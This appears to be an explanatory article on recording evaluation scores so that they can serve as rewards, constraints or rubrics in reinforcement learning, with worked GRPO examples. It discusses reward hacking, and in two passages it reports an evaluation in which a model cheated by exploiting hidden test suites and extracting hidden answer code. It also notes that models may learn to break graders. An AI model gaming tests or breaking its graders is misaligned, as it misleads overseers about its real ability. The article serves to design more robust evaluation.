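# How to report evaluation results so that they can serve as rewards, constraints and rubrics

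## What does an evaluation harness measure, and what does an optimizer need from it?

An evaluation harness is software that runs an AI model on a set of tasks, grades its outputs and reports the results. Developers use harnesses to compare models, decide whether a new version is fit for release, and find out what an update has broken. Well-known examples include LM Eval, HELM and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. For most of their history, harnesses have produced reports for people to read. Developers now also use the reported scores in training, where an algorithm adjusts the model to improve them. A report that works well for human readers can be poorly suited to this use.

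### From task to average

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, distinguishes harnesses from benchmarks, although people often use the words interchangeably. A benchmark specifies what to measure (the tasks, data, reference answers and scoring metrics), and a harness does the measuring, from calling the model to handling errors and reporting results. A sound metric still gives unreliable numbers if the harness software is fragile.

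A run starts with a task, which is one test with a fixed input and a stated criterion for success. The harness sends the input to the model and collects the response. In LM Eval, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), every request takes text as input and returns either text or a probability, so the same task can run on very different models. The response is harder to define for an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of what the agent did from the outcome, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

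A grader then scores the response. The grader may be a program that runs tests or compares strings, a second language model (usually called a judge), or a person. Programs are fast and repeatable but reject valid answers that their designers did not foresee. Judges can handle open-ended answers but are somewhat inconsistent, and people are slow and expensive. Of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied, 89.5% support scoring by fixed rules and 61.4% let the user set up a judge.

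A single task can require several graders and yield metrics in different units. In an example from Anthropic, an agent must repair a login system that accepts empty passwords. Tests check that the system now rejects them, a static analysis tool scans the code for errors and security problems, and a judge grades code quality. The harness also logs the number of steps, the tokens used and the response time.

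Finally, the harness averages over tasks, and over repeated attempts at each task, since a model's output varies from run to run. Zhao and colleagues found that 96.5% of harnesses compute means or similar aggregates, but only 22.8% quantify the uncertainty around them. Most users therefore get an average with no indication of whether a difference between two models exceeds chance. The score also depends on how repeated attempts are combined. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts and gets three tries at each task, the probability that all three succeed is about 42%, and the probability that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

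### Readers and optimizers

A person who reads a report can weigh one metric against another, distrust a figure or go back to the transcripts. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, relied on readers' ability to do this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. But it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software, and the estimate depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts. R&D World reported estimates of about 11.3 hours if METR counted the attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it discarded them, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. A reader can still learn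 from them that the model's ability remains uncertain and that it cheats a lot.

An optimizer is any procedure that changes a model in response to its scores. It acts only on the numbers it gets, so a caveat in the accompanying text has no effect. If METR's runs had been training runs, the algorithm would have needed a definite score for each cheating attempt. Scoring the attempts as successes would make cheating more common. Scoring them as failures would discourage cheating, at least where the grader detects it. Leaving them out would give the algorithm no signal about cheating.

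An optimizer also learns from grading errors that a careful reader would catch. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. An optimizer using the original grades would have pushed the model towards giving more decimal places. Omissions can also teach the wrong behaviour. Anthropic warns that if a harness tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may learn to search for almost everything. Its team had to add queries that the model should answer from memory.

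People also cannot check the scores one by one during training. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so one pass over the questions would require about 9.2 million scores.

Evaluation reports usually lead with an average over tasks, which is what a reader needs to choose between models. That average does not show which responses training should encourage. An optimizer therefore needs a score for every response, including crashed and dishonest ones, on a scale that makes responses comparable.

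### Reward, constraint, rubric

Developers put metrics to work in training in three main ways.

A *reward* is the single number per response that training is meant to increase. A higher reward is always better. If the reward is the number of tests passed, a response that passes nine tests out of ten gets a higher reward than one that passes eight, and training still favors passing all ten.

A *constraint* is a limit that a metric must meet, however much the other metrics improve. If a response must arrive within two seconds, an answer in one second meets the limit no better than an answer in 1.9, and an answer in five seconds breaks it, however good the answer is. Anthropic's guide makes a related distinction for human readers between capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate and leave room for improvement, and regression evaluations, which should stay near 100% so that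 a drop reveals backsliding. Capability evaluations suit rewards, and regression evaluations suit constraints.

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria that a grader applies to a response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it as a set of criteria *c*₁ to *c*ₖ for a given prompt, each covering a dimension such as correctness, clarity or safety. In the basic version, the grader scores each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted sum

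$$r = \sum_{k} w_k \, s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion *k* and $w_k$ its weight. A rubric thus describes where a score comes from, while "reward" and "constraint" describe what training does with the score afterwards. A rubric grade can serve as either. So can most metrics: a developer may reward every additional test passed, or demand that all tests pass and reward something else. With several metrics, the developer also needs a rule for combining them, and Anthropic mentions weighted totals, all-must-pass schemes and mixtures of the two.

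Moving a metric from the reward to a constraint does not remove the need for judgement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that training under constraints can prevent misbehaviour caused by a flawed reward, but that it shifts the difficulty from designing the reward to choosing the constraints and weights.

### Proxies and reward hacking

In all three uses, the metric is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal developers cannot measure directly or cannot fully write down. For example, passing tests stands in for correct code, and a judge's grade of an explanation stands in for whether the user understood it.

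*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without the improvement that the score should track. Researchers often treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification of the underlying mistakes into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. In coding, a misweighted reward combines the right metrics in the wrong proportions, for example by giving so much credit for speed that correctness hardly counts. An ontological error replaces the intended concept with a different one, for example by scoring an explanation's length instead of its clarity. A scope error measures the right thing over too narrow a range, for example with a test suite that has no test for empty input.

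*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal reason to doubt that a developer could find a proxy that is safe to optimize without limit. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. A policy is the model seen as a rule for producing responses, and the rule may involve chance. If every possible policy is allowed, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward gives training nothing to learn from.

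This standard is very strict, and Laidlaw and colleagues propose one closer to practice. They argue that designers pick a proxy because it correlates with the goal in the behaviour they have in mind. Their example is a simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is a short total commute, and average speed looks like a reasonable proxy because faster traffic means shorter commutes under typical human driving. Their definition requires a positive correlation between proxy and true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, the policy optimization starts from. Reward hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

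The definition excludes metrics that were never related to the goal and policies that improve a little less than their designers hoped, both of which an informal definition might include. It also excludes cases where the score rises while quality stays the same, which ordinary usage counts as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. In each setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when they optimized the proxy alone, and the true reward ended below its starting point. This seriously limits what a harness designer can conclude from a study showing that a metric agrees well with human judgement of the current model. Such a study supports using the metric to report on that model, but it is weak evidence about the model that training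 on the metric will produce.

### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities so that responses with high rewards become more likely. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become a common method for doing this.

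GRPO begins by drawing a group of *G* responses to one prompt from the current policy. A grader gives them rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the *advantage* of response *i*. It is positive if the response scored above the group's mean. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. One further term limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and another penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model.

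Every token in a response gets the same advantage (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). If an answer contains a clear explanation and a dangerous line of code, training reinforces or discourages both equally, according to the answer's total score.

The formula also makes every score relative. Adding ten points to all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, and if all responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) connects the large number of samples per prompt in typical GRPO runs with this need to compare responses. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention for the standard deviation also matters; the calculations below divide by *G*,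 as Wang and colleagues do, rather than by *G* − 1.

The sizes of the scores may matter to an optimizer, beyond right and wrong. *DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO with a simpler method that reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores incorrect ones. GRPO did better on two benchmarks, and the paper attributes this to reinforcing and penalizing responses by different amounts. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the simpler method took its scores from a rule that checked the answer, while GRPO took them from a trained reward model.

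The same paper found that after reinforcement learning, the majority answer among several samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. It concluded that training had mostly increased the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce. On that reading, the reward largely selects among behaviours the model already has, so it matters a great deal which ones it selects.

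### Four answers to one request

Suppose a user asks for code that looks up customer records, and the policy writes four answers. The harness reports three metrics for each answer: the share of tests passed, a security check (1 if it finds no flaw, 0 if it finds one), and the quality of the explanation, which a judge grades from 0 to 1 using a rubric.

| Answer | Tests passed | No security flaw | Explanation quality |
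|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the share of tests passed were the whole reward, the group's mean would be 0.825 and its standard deviation about 0.205. Answer A would then have an advantage of (1.0 − 0.825) / 0.205, or about +0.86. Repeating the calculation with each metric as the only reward gives these advantages:

| Answer | Reward: tests passed | Reward: no security flaw | Reward: explanation quality |
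|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.86 | −1.73 | +0.78 |
| B | −0.12 | +0.58 | −0.47 |
| C | −1.59 | +0.58 | +1.09 |
| D | +0.86 | +0.58 | −1.41 |

Every answer has at least one strength and one weakness. Reinforcing A would encourage code that works and is well explained but has a security hole. D is correct and safe, but the user may not be able to follow it. C has a very clear explanation, but its program fails half its tests. B is mediocre on two counts and excellent only on safety, where C and D match it. A developer looking at the first table could say that the best answer depends on what the code is for, or could ask for a fifth answer. GRPO needs one number for each of the four before it can take a step, so someone has to decide which answer those numbers should favour.

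## What should be recorded with each score?

A benchmark average cannot train a model, because training compares individual responses. The four answers to the customer-records request score 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0 on their tests, an average of 0.825. If a harness kept only the average and a developer gave each answer a reward of 0.825, every advantage in GRPO would be zero, so the harness has to keep the four separate scores.

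The record also has to list each metric separately, because accuracy alone can make two systems look equally good when they differ in speed and cost. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) compares two agent programs, Codex and OpenClaw, that ran the same model on the CocoaBench benchmark. Both reached 45.1% accuracy, but Codex took 378 seconds and cost about $0.70 per task on average, while OpenClaw took 502 seconds and cost $1.00.

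### What a number needs around it

The first thing to record with a score is whether higher or lower is better. Batzner and colleagues point out that 0.31 is a good score on a toxicity metric, where lower is better, but a poor one on a coding metric that measures the share of problems solved. A person would notice the difference, but an optimizer that raises every score would make the model more toxic.

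The record should also give the range and type of the score. A score of 0.9 is high on a scale from 0 to 1 but low on a scale from 0 to 10. The type may be binary, continuous or ordinal. An ordinal metric has ordered levels, such as low, medium and high. A harness may store these as 1, 2 and 3, but the numbers give only the order of the levels. GRPO subtracts and divides these numbers, so it treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high.

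Each score should be recorded with the exact name of its metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For the model Llama-2-7B on one standard text collection, Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Both figures describe the same prediction error in different units. Benchmark names cause similar confusion. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) trace a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a particular version of that benchmark, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. They recommend storing this whole path with the score.

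It is just as important to record the judge model, its prompt and the harness version. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with one harness and 48.8 with another. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores from evaluations with the same name can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In GRPO, a stricter grader does no harm if it lowers every score in a group by the same amount, because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. But if an update makes the judge stricter halfway through a group, the answers graded after the update will look worse than the others.

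A record should separate repeated answers to one prompt, which show how much the model varies, from repeated gradings of one answer, which show how much the grader varies. Without repeated gradings, nobody can tell whether a difference between 0.8 and 0.9 is real. Some developers also need the spread of these gradings to calculate the confidence bounds they use when enforcing a limit.

Finally, the record should include the grader's reasons for the score. The judge in OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to the company's grading tools, returns a number and a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion. GRPO uses only the number, but the steps help a developer tell whether a low grade came from a bad answer or from an error in grading a good one.

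### How harnesses store results

Most harnesses can save this level of detail, but each has its own layout. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for three of them.

| Harness | Result files | Scores for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | One log with sections for settings, overall results and individual samples | In the samples section, with the messages and, where available, error traces |
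| HELM | A directory of files for settings, requests and statistics | In a file of statistics per instance; prompts and outputs are in another file |
| LM Eval | A results file with the metrics for each task | In a separate samples file, if the user has turned on sample logging |

The layouts also differ in how they record what a score means. LM Eval has a setting for whether higher is better, and the converter reverses it to fill a field for whether lower is better. The converter takes the range from a table of known metrics and leaves it blank for any other metric, so a metric a team invented for its own training run may have no range.

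Conversion can also remove score differences that are needed for training. Inspect can combine the scores for a sample into one reduced value, and the converter uses this value instead of the sample's direct score when both exist. This makes sense for a leaderboard, but if several attempts at one prompt all receive the same reduced value, their advantages are zero, as they would be with a benchmark average. For HELM, the converter uses an exact-match score if there is one and otherwise checks the output against the correct reference answers. This suits questions with one right answer, but it would probably lose a graded score for an open-ended explanation.

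### What Every Eval Ever standardizes

The Every Eval Ever schema (Batzner et al., June 2026) provides one format for results from harnesses, papers and leaderboards. Its public database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results that came in 31 formats.

Each evaluation run has an aggregate record that identifies the source of the results, the harness, the model and the generation settings. For every metric, the `metric_config` block specifies the score's type, its range and whether lower is better. It can also include the judge model and its prompt. The `score_details` block contains the score and, optionally, its standard error, confidence interval and sample count.

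An optional companion file has one line per response for each metric, so answer A would need three lines with the same run and sample identifiers. Each line contains the prompt, the output or full transcript, the score, and a yes-or-no verdict on correctness. It may also include token counts, response time and an error message.

Most of the fields are optional so that the database can accept incomplete results, and many remain empty. Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 formats equally and found that, on average, only 30% of results included a sample count and 23% included the sampling temperature. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their data lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Teams can fill these gaps if they run their own harness, but usually not if they want to build rewards from public results.

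The schema is also still under discussion. EvalEval's *Review summary*, which collects contributors' comments up to July 2026, lists 79 open comments and none resolved. One contributor objects that the schema has no way to mark an average over a whole suite of benchmarks. HELM's "mean win rate" therefore looks like any other benchmark result. A program that turned every entry into a reward would count the same tasks twice, once in their own entries and once in the average.

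For training, the schema lacks dedicated fields for five things:

- An identifier for each attempt. The sample identifier refers to the benchmark task, so all answers to one prompt share it. GRPO has to tell the answers apart and also know that they belong together.
- The role of the metric: whether it serves as a reward, as a constraint or only as information.
- The total reward and the rule that produced it.
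- The number and spread of repeated gradings of one response. The uncertainty fields describe the metric's result over the whole run.
- The validity of the score and the cause of any fault. The error field takes free text and covers refusals, timeouts and API errors alike. A refusal is the model's own behaviour, but an API error usually is not.

If developers put all of these in the free-form metadata field, every team would choose its own names and the benefit of a shared schema would be lost.

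Some training services already cover part of the list. In AWS's *Running evaluations and interpreting results*, a guide to Amazon's SageMaker platform, every response has a total reward and a list of metrics. A metric has the type "Reward" if training uses it and "Metric" if it is only for analysis. The rule for calculating the total matters too. In the guide's sample record, the only metric of type "Reward" has a value of 0.90, but the total is 0.75, and the record doesn't show how the total was calculated.

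### When the grader fails

Sometimes a run produces no valid score because the judge's server is down, the grading program has a bug, or the model's code never finishes. Many tools then record a zero.

With OpenAI's graders, a developer can write a Python function that takes the model's output and the reference data and returns a number. If the function crashes or returns an invalid number, the grade is 0. The function has two minutes to run and no network access, so one that tries to call an outside service is likely to fail. If the developer uses a judge instead, any non-numeric output also counts as 0. The training algorithm cannot distinguish these zeros from the grade of a worthless answer.

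DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*, part of the documentation for a framework that optimizes language-model programs, explains a similar default. If a metric fails, DSPy substitutes a failure score, normally 0.0, so that one bad example does not lose the user the other 999 scores. A separate setting limits the number of failures allowed. The default is reasonable when scores are averaged, because one false zero among a thousand scores between 0 and 1 lowers the mean by at most 0.001. The same zero can do far more damage in a group of four responses.

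An example from OpenAI shows what happens when a grader combines several scores. The model has to output a person's name and email address. One grader compares the name with the reference and gives a similarity from 0 to 1, so a small misspelling costs little. Another gives the email address 1 if it matches exactly and 0 otherwise. The output formula is the average:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{name} + \text{email}}{2}$$

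The reward is 1 if both fields are right, 0.95 if the email is right and the name has a similarity of 0.9, and 0.5 if the name is right and the email is wrong.

Now suppose the developer replaces the name grader with a judge, and the judge returns "correct" instead of a number. The name score becomes 0, so a perfect answer gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as an answer with a completely wrong name and the right email. Recording the two scores separately would show which answers have the wrong email, but a wrong name and a judge error would both still produce a name score of 0 and an email score of 1. The record also needs an error flag to distinguish these two cases.

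According to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference, the output of a grader test run includes the total reward, the separate rewards and eleven error flags. The flags cover problems such as unreadable judge output, a refusal by the judge, a server error and a crash in a Python grader. A developer who saves only the total loses the rest.

Zero is also not always the worst score. OpenAI lets developers choose the judge's range, and its guide mentions a judge that returns −1 if the input fails a condition. If a failed grading were recorded as 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, it would count as a middling score, and an answer that deserved −1 would score higher by making the judge fail. On a metric where lower is better, such as toxicity, that 0 would look like a perfect result.

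OpenAI is retiring these tools. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company announced on June 3, 2026 that existing evaluations on its Evals platform would become read-only on October 31 and that the platform would shut down on November 30. The graders for evaluations will shut down with it. A separate OpenAI table already lists them as read-only and recommends moving to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool. Graders for fine-tuning follow a different timetable. Since July, only organizations that have recently used a fine-tuned model can start new training jobs, and from January 6, 2027 they won't be able to either.

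### Zero, missing or rerun

The running example shows how much the treatment of a fault matters. Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed, and the test server crashes while it is grading answer D, which would have passed every test. The developer can record a zero, leave D out of the group, or run the tests again. The advantages are as follows:

| Answer | Rerun succeeds | Fault recorded as zero | Fault recorded as missing |
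|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.86 | +1.13 | +1.14 |
| B | −0.12 | +0.60 | +0.16 |
| C | −1.59 | −0.20 | −1.30 |
| D | +0.86 | −1.53 | none |

If D gets a zero, training discourages it more than any other answer, even though it is a correct program. Training also encourages B, which fails a fifth of its tests, and hardly discourages C, which fails half. If faults occur at random, these errors mostly add noise, because they affect good and bad answers alike. But faults often depend on the answer. For example, if a time limit on the grader mainly affects slow programs, giving them zeros will train the model to write fast ones, even where the slow program is correct.

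Public records also contain false zeros. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones. On one reasoning benchmark, the Pythia model's official outputs were empty and scored zero. The new run produced text, with low but non-zero scores. Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model was served, so the official zeros do not measure Pythia's reasoning.

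In the table, leaving out the faulty run distorts the advantages less than scoring it as zero. D has no influence, and the advantages of B and C stay closer to their correct values, although B's changes sign. A's advantage is about as inflated as it is with a zero. But leaving out faulty runs can let bad answers avoid a penalty. If C crashed the test server, it would avoid its penalty of −1.59. Training would not directly encourage the crash, but answers that crash the server would become relatively more common as other weak answers became less likely.

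A missing score also has to be clearly marked as missing. Version 0.2.0 of the Every Eval Ever schema allows −1 for "unknown" on metrics with levels, and an optimizer that treated this as an ordinary number would rank an ungraded answer below the worst graded one. If a response has no numeric score, the project's converter for LM Eval writes 0.0 and marks the response as incorrect. In AWS's system, errors that the grading function does not catch lead to missing results, which a developer may not notice without counting the rows.

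Rerunning the grader gives the right advantages if the fault was temporary. The harness should regrade the same response, because drawing a new one removes the response that broke the grader from the data, which has the same drawback as a missing score. It should regrade only after a fault, since regrading every low score would raise grades by luck. If the response itself causes the crash, more attempts will not help, so the harness needs a retry limit.

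How to score a failure depends on its cause. If the model's code does not compile or never finishes, the answer should get the lowest score on the scale. If the grader or its server has failed, the harness should grade the answer again and record the score as missing if every retry fails. If the cause is unclear, the score should count as missing until someone has looked at the transcript. The harness should also report how often each grader fails, because a rising rate during training may mean that the model has learned to break the grader.

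### When a valid score is undeserved

Cheating is harder to handle than a crash because the run finishes and the grader returns a valid score. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

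METR's three ways of treating such runs led to time-horizon estimates that differ in precision as well as in size:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The same could happen in training. If a model cheats mostly on long tasks and the developer discards those runs, the model will learn mainly from short tasks.

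A harness should therefore store the test result and the verdict on cheating in separate fields. If it changed the score of a cheating run from 1 to 0, nobody could later calculate the other two estimates or correct a mistaken accusation. The record should also include the full prompt, since METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### A complete record for answer A

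The tables below give a record for answer A, with invented details where the example has none so far. Some fields apply to the whole response:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Customer-records request, with full text |
| Response | A, one of four in group 17, with full transcript |
| Model | Training checkpoint 1200, temperature 1.0 |
| Harness | Version 2.3 |
| Cheating check | Nothing found |
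| Total reward and rule | Not yet chosen |

The others apply to a single metric. The security scanner counts flaws, so a lower raw result is better. The score reverses this so that higher is better for all three metrics. No metric has a fixed role until the developer decides how to use it.

| Field | Tests passed | No security flaw | Explanation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
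| Raw result | 10 of 10 tests | 1 flaw | Grades of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 |
| Direction | Higher is better | Higher is better | Higher is better |
| Range | 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Type | Continuous | Binary | Continuous |
| Grader | Test suite, version 4 | Scanner, version 2.1 | Judge model, version 3, with prompt version 7 |
| Number of gradings | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | Not measured | Not measured | Standard deviation of 0.08 |
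| Reason | Every test passed | User input goes unchecked into a database query | Clear steps, but one term lacks an explanation |
| Status | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Role in training | Not yet chosen | Not yet chosen | Not yet chosen |

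## How does the scale of one score change what a model learns?

The record for answer A gives its test result as 1.0, or 10 of 10 tests. A developer who wants to train on that metric alone still has to choose a scale for it. Some choices make no difference. Scoring from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, for example, leaves every GRPO advantage the same. The scale matters when it changes the gaps between scores relative to one another. The simplest such change is to give an answer 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise:

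| Answer | Tests passed | Advantage, share of tests | Advantage, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.86 | +1.00 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.12 | −1.00 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.59 | −1.00 |
| D | 1.0 | +0.86 | +1.00 |

If the reward is the share of tests passed, training hardly discourages B. If the reward is only pass or fail, training discourages B as much as C, although B fails two tests and C fails five.

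### Groups without a signal

Pass-or-fail scoring has a cost that grows with the difficulty of the task. Let *p* be the probability that one response passes. The *G* responses in a group are independent draws, so all of them pass with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. In either case the scores are equal, so the chance that a group gives no signal is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

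For a task that the model passes 5% of the time, with eight responses per group, this is 0.05⁸ + 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Two thirds of the computation spent on that task teaches the model nothing. Larger groups help, but slowly when successes are rare:

| Chance of passing | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
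| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task the model passes 95% of the time gives no signal as often as one it fails 95% of the time. A benchmark average can hide tasks that are too easy or too hard. A model with an average pass rate of 50% might pass each task half the time, which is ideal for training, or it might always pass half the tasks and never pass the others, and then no group gives any signal.

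GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes. If one response in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. A single false pass on a hard task can therefore strongly reinforce a wrong response.

Silent groups are common in practice. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with ten responses per problem and up to four attempts per response. Under pass-or-fail scoring, 60% to 70% of the groups typically gave no signal.

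### What partial credit pays for

Partial credit fills this gap. If four programs pass 8, 5, 5 and 2 of ten tests, pass-or-fail scoring gives all of them 0. Scoring them by the share of tests passed gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training can begin before the model has solved the task. OpenAI advises using smooth scores for a similar reason.

However, partial credit can reward work that will never be finished. Suppose the model has two ways to write the program. A shortcut always passes eight of the ten tests but can never pass the other two. A proper solution passes all ten if the model gets it right, which happens half the time, and none if it makes a mistake. The shortcut scores 0.8 on average and the proper solution scores 0.5, so partial credit trains the model to write a program that never fully works. Pass-or-fail scoring gives the shortcut 0 and the proper solution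 an average of 0.5. With partial credit, the proper solution scores higher on average only when the model gets it right more than 80% of the time, and a model that mostly practises the shortcut may not reach that point.

A bonus for passing every test reduces the problem. If a developer halves the partial credit and adds 0.5 for a full pass, the shortcut earns 0.4 and the proper solution still earns 0.5. But this works only in groups where some answer earns the bonus. In all other groups, every score is halved, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the original advantages, so shrinking partial credit does not reduce its influence there.

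### Experiments with strict and partial scores

Partial credit helps most clearly when the model starts with no successes. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen the solutions. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

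Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as the formula predicts for *p* = 0. Training on the share of tests passed made early progress but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. Sun and colleagues succeeded by starting with partial credit and then switching to pass or fail. For about 450 steps the model still solved under 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Partial credit had brought the model close enough to find a few full solutions, but the pass-or-fail reward was needed to make those solutions more likely.

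On more ordinary programming problems, partial credit has brought little lasting benefit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with each reward, keeping all other settings the same, in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They used GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of 403 test problems solved in one try and in at least one of 16 tries.

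| Model and method | One try, pass or fail | One try, share of tests | 16 tries, pass or fail | 16 tries, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the first of these models initially learned faster with partial credit, but the advantage disappeared as training went on. Most of the differences in the final one-try results are small enough to be due to chance. The results for 16 tries are more informative, because pass-or-fail scoring did better in all four comparisons.

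Li and colleagues also tried switching from partial credit to pass or fail after a third of the training, much as Sun and colleagues had done, and found no clear gain. One likely reason is that their model could already solve most of the training problems. But partial credit didn't help with the remaining problems either. The model trained with partial credit solved 45 training problems that the model trained with pass or fail missed, and missed 52 that the other model solved. The puzzles in Sun and colleagues' experiment all belonged to one family, so a method learned on one puzzle could help with the next, which may matter as much as the reward.

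### Why passing more tests can mislead

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in 392 problems where no sampled program had passed every test. One problem asks for a grid in which each cell contains the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied all the cells together and divided by each one. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became too large and it ran out of time. Another program took a better approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Partial credit therefore trained the model toward the brute-force approach, which could not work, and away from one that needed a small repair.

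To find out how common this was, they had the model DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with a correct solution and classify it as fixable or as a dead end. In 57.4% of the problems, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one fixable program had a negative one. They also applied single training updates and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. On average, its likelihood hardly rose, because the effects of different programs in the group cancelled out. This second test supports the first result and does not depend on DeepSeek-R1's judgement.

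Wang, Liu and colleagues identify a different problem, which is that easy tests outnumber hard ones. For 53% of the problems in their training set, more than nine tenths of the tests were ones Qwen3-8B already passed over 80% of the time. In a suite with nine easy tests and one hard one, a program that passes only the easy tests scores 0.9. A program that passes the hard test but fails two easy ones scores 0.8, even though it solves the part the model has yet to learn. If the nine easy tests together counted as much as the hard one, the first program would score 0.5 and the second 0.89.

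Their method, VeRPO, works on this principle. It gives less weight to a test if many other tests have a similar pass rate, and more weight if the model rarely passes it. It also adds a separate reward for passing the whole suite. On problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, the results were as follows:

| Reward | Problems solved in one try |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, standard GRPO | 31.6% |
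| Share of tests passed | 29.4% |
| Reweighted partial credit | 37.6% |
| Reweighted partial credit and full-pass reward (VeRPO) | 40.4% |

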